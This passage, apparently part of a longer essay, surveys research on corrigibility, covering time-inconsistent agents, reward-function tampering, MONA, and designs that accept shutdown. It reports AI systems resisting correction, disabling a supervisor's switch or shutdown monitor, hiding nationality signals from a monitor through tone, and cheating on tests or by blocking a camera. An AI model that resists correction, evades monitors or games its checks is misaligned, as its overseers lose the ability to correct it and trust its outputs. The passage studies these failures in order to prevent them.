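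| Plan | What would happen | Standard | TI-considering | TI-ignoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the user's square | The user corrects the settings, and a diamond is in place for 17 steps | 17 | −17 | 17 |
| Walk round the user | A rock is in place for 15 steps | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Walk round the user and change the diamond setting | A rock and a diamond are in place for 11 steps | 22 | 0 | 11 |

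In Everitt and colleagues' grid, the standard agent changes the setting and gathers both rocks and diamonds. The TI-considering agent avoids the user and gathers rocks. The TI-ignoring agent expects to gather a rock whichever way it goes, so it takes the shortest route, which crosses the user's square. The user then corrects its settings, and it gathers the diamond instead.

The TI-ignoring agent accepts the correction but doesn't seek it. If the user stood away from the shortest route, the agent would have no reason to visit them and would go on gathering rocks.

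### The claims and their assumptions

Everitt and colleagues derive their claims from causal diagrams. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a chain of causes runs from its action, through that thing, to its reward. For the TI-considering agent, one such chain runs from its action to the next reward function, then to the next self's action, and then to results the present self values. The TI-ignoring agent plans as if the next reward function had no effect on the next action, so this chain gives it no reason to influence that function.

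These diagrams can rule out a reason, but they can't prove that an agent has one, so the first claim is only that a standard agent may have a reason to tamper with its reward function. It has none if, for example, the function already gives the maximum reward in every state. The second claim is that a TI-considering agent's only possible reason to influence its reward function is to preserve it. The third is that a TI-ignoring agent has no reason to influence it at all.

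The second claim needs all three of the following assumptions, and the third needs the first and last.

- The reward function is private, so it affects the world only through what the agent does. This fails if another agent can read the function and will cooperate only with agents that value cooperation. The first agent may then change its function to win the other's trust.
- The reward function carries no information about how the world works. This fails if the user's reaction to a changed function would tell the agent something useful, since it might then change the function to see the reaction. A TI-ignoring agent avoids this problem because it plans as if its later selves won't observe later reward functions.
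- The reward depends on the state of the world and not on the reward function itself. This fails if developers pay the agent a bonus for accepting corrections, because it may then try to cause them.

One of Hudson's simulations shows the last failure. An agent collects fruit, and picking an unripe fruit under supervision triggers an update to its goal. When the agent received a large bonus for updates, it often ignored a ripe fruit beside it and went after a supervised unripe one.

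### What carries over from discounting

The agents in the grid count every step equally, so their inconsistency doesn't come from discounting. Their preferences change because someone edits the reward function, not because time passes. This is not a preference reversal in the sense used so far.

The planning problem is the same, though, because the present self must act before later selves that will want something else. The TI-considering agent is a sophisticated planner, and the TI-ignoring agent is a naive one. Like the hyperbolic agent that procrastinated, the naive agent wrongly expects its later selves to share its goals, so it has no motive to resist correction.

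An agent that does not foresee updates to its objective can still waste effort. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that first pushes rocks into the goal area and then has to remove them to make room for diamonds. An agent that foresaw the update might have left the area clear, but it might also have avoided the user.

A TI-ignoring agent also does nothing to protect its reward function from accidents. It could even cut its users off unintentionally, because if the shortest route ran through the cable that carried their corrections, it would have no reason to go around. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two designs depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function or to let users change it.

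Retraining can create a similar inconsistency without changing the reward function. Everitt and colleagues consider agents whose reward depends on their internal beliefs, a design meant to stop them from fooling their own sensors. Suppose such an agent records 90 per cent confidence that a diamond is in the goal area as (0.9, 0.1), but after further training records the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). The reward function still uses the old encoding, so the agent now prefers the opposite of what it preferred before. A TI-considering agent may therefore resist training that only improves its predictions, while a TI-ignoring agent can be built to have no such reason to resist.

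### Training methods that ignore interventions

An agent's learning method can make it naive in this way. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) analyse what agents learn when a supervisor sometimes overrides their actions.

Suppose a direct route is worth 10, but the supervisor stops the agent on it half the time, which leaves the agent with nothing. A detour that disables the supervisor's switch is worth 9. Q-learning, a standard method, values each action as if the agent will then take the best available action. An agent trained this way values the direct route at 10 and takes it, although it will earn only 5 on average. An agent trained by a method that scores whole policies by the rewards they earn will learn to take the detour.

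Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning converges on the policy that would be best if nobody intervened. Another common method, Sarsa, updates its estimates using the next action, which can mean either the action the agent chose or the action the supervisor allowed. Sarsa ignores interventions in the first case but not in the second, so developers can't tell from a method's name alone whether it ignores them. An agent that ignores interventions will also fail to avoid damage to itself, since damage can also make its actions differ from its choices.

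These results concern overridden actions. Everitt and colleagues suggest that the results also apply to updated reward functions, where Q-learning is naturally TI-ignoring and some forms of Sarsa are TI-considering. Both papers build on earlier work by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong on agents that are safe to interrupt. Hudson objects that Orseau and Armstrong's approach requires a model of the world that leaves out the agent and the shutdown signals. This is a serious restriction for an AI that knows it is a program under supervision.

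### Learning the users' goal

Another design gives the agent a fixed objective of achieving whatever its users want, but leaves it uncertain what that is. A correction then changes the agent's beliefs rather than its preferences, much as surviving another day changed the beliefs of Sozou's agent. The agent can therefore be time-consistent and still welcome correction. Everitt and colleagues find that this agent visits the user in the grid as soon as possible, provided it knows that the user's updates are trustworthy.

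The designers must give the agent an assumption about how reliable corrections are. The agent can't learn this from its rewards, because it never observes the rewards its users intend. Suppose it is 99 per cent sure that its users want rocks, and believes that each correction has an independent 90 per cent chance of being right. After one correction in favour of diamonds, it gives diamonds a probability of 8 per cent and keeps gathering rocks. A second correction raises the probability to 45 per cent, which is still too low for it to switch. It switches after the third, which raises the probability to 88 per cent. If it believed that a mistaken user would keep repeating the same mistake, it would never switch.

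Such an agent also has a reason to make its users' feedback more informative. This is usually desirable, but Everitt and colleagues warn that the agent might interrogate people forcefully to find out what they want.

Everitt and colleagues describe a variant that avoids the assumption about reliability. The agent works out what reward function its users would have given it if it had followed some harmless fixed policy, such as going to the user and staying there. It can learn from experience how users make updates, but it may ignore a real correction that they wouldn't have made in the imagined case. This is likely to include corrections prompted by the agent's own misbehaviour. The researchers suggest making the agent TI-ignoring about the learning process itself, so that its users can replace that process if it causes problems.

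All these versions assume that users have a single fixed goal. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They adapt an example from Parfit in which Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. An AI assistant that serves his present ambition will make him a poet and keep him one, even though he will be unhappy. If the assistant instead serves whatever Derek wants at each moment, it has an incentive to give him wants that are easier to satisfy.

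Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives for an AI assistant whose user's preferences can change. Each either risks rewarding unwanted influence on the user or is so cautious that the AI may do nothing. So even if the AI learns what people want, the designer still has to decide which of a user's conflicting selves it should serve as the user changes.

### Short horizons

An agent that cares only about the current step has no reason to protect its later objectives. Strictly speaking, it is time-inconsistent, because on Monday it is indifferent between Tuesday's options, but on Tuesday it prefers some to others. This inconsistency causes no conflict, because the agent makes no plan on Monday that it could abandon on Tuesday. Taken literally, Miller and Yampolskiy's advice would rule out this design.

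An agent that maximises only its current step's reward won't prepare for anything. *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by adding an approval score to each step's reward. The score is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. The agent still maximises only the current step's total, so its foresight comes from the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent has an incentive to influence its current reward and approval but not any later ones.

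Farquhar and colleagues wanted to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent takes several steps to earn a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. In one test, a language model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected them using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time.

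With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and then used that signal to decide. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, its score fell sharply. The model trained with MONA received the same rewards but didn't learn to do this, because its first step wasn't reinforced for helping the second.

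The source of the approval matters. In a further experiment, the researchers let a frozen model finish the task and used the result as the approval score. The hidden hints returned because the first step was again rewarded for what happened later.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) examined approval that a program learns from examples. The Camera Dropbox test comes from the original MONA study. The agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, but it can score twice by first blocking a camera. In data released with that study, the agent cheated in 91.5 per cent of cases under ordinary training and in none under MONA with perfect approval. In Heath's best run with learned approval, the agent also never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9 per cent of the time, against 99.9 per cent under perfect approval. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about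 a million in the original study, and mostly ran each version once. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat, so we can't yet tell from these runs whether learned approval is safe.

MONA also has drawbacks that better training wouldn't remove. An agent trained this way won't learn strategies whose value the overseer can't foresee, including very good ones. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts took for a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant. MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step either. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose failures they thought developers could still detect and fix.

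Shortening the horizon can prevent some manipulation, but it can also introduce new problems. Carroll and colleagues describe a system that could turn a user, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates the first attempt at −100, but once converted he rates each further one at +100, so the total over three steps is +100. A one-step system would count only the −100, so it has no reason to start. But it does have a reason to show clickbait, which attracts users now and loses their trust later. A system with a longer horizon would take that loss into account.

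### Using the AI's own forecast

Hudson combines a one-step horizon with a forecast made by the AI instead of an overseer. The aim is an agent that performs as well as one with the original goal but accepts updates. The method first lets the agent refuse any update without penalty, so it has no reason to spend effort preventing one. It then scores each action by how well the agent would achieve the original goal if it took that action and refused updates. The agent receives this score whether it refuses or accepts, plus a small bonus for accepting.

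Suppose an agent receives a reward of 10 for reaching a target and has a 50% chance of receiving a shutdown request on the way. It can prevent the request by first pressing a button, which reduces its total reward by 1. Accepting the request earns a bonus of 0.1.

| Action | Value under the original goal | Value under the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly and refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go directly and accept shutdown | 5 | 10.1 |
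| Press the button and refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button and accept shutdown | 9 | 9.1 |

Under the new goal the agent goes directly to the target and accepts shutdown if the request comes. Unlike the large bonus in the fruit simulation, the 0.1 bonus doesn't make the agent seek updates, because the agent gets it whether or not a request arrives.

Hudson proves that the new goal does not reduce performance as long as nobody requests an update. The proof requires conditions much like those of Everitt and colleagues. The original goal must not include its own survival, and an action must have the same effects on the world whatever goal the agent has.

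Hudson also tested the idea on three language models, using coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. The models were told that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When the prompt instructed them to pass the tests and said they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73 per cent of the time. When the prompt gave them the transformed goal instead, they disabled it 1 per cent of the time. They still tried to cheat in about 92 per cent of cases, since the original goal rewarded passing. The new goal came from instructions, not training, so the result may mainly show that the models follow instructions about shutdown.

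If an overseer makes the forecast, the agent is limited to plans that people can recognise as good. If the AI makes its own forecast, it can choose better plans, but also harmful ones that happen to suit the original goal.

### What each design gives up

| Design | Response to a correction | What the designer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent preferences, with updates foreseen | Has a reason to resist | Easy correction |
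| Naive planning about updates | Accepts it but doesn't seek it | Preparation for changes, and protection of the goal against accidents |
| Learning the users' goal | Seeks it if the users seem reliable | Certainty that the agent will follow a correction |
| One-step horizon with an overseer's approval | Has no long-term reason to resist | Good plans that the overseer can't foresee |
| One-step horizon with the AI's own forecast | Slightly prefers to accept | A human check on each step's purpose |

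The first two designs are easier to combine than the table suggests. An agent can discount consistently and still be naive about updates to its reward function. Its discounting would give it no reason to abandon its plans, so it wouldn't procrastinate as the hyperbolic agent did. It would mispredict its later selves only when its users changed its reward function. This design would follow Miller and Yampolskiy's advice about discounting without giving the agent a motive to resist correction.

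Consistent discounting doesn't seem to reduce performance much either. Moghimi and colleagues trained a time-consistent program that scored higher than a standard exponential program in 40 of 50 Atari games, with a median improvement of 51 per cent. As in their other comparisons, the program's clock and multiple horizons may account for some of the gain. Nobody changed the programs' goals during a game, so the comparison doesn't test how a consistent agent responds to correction.
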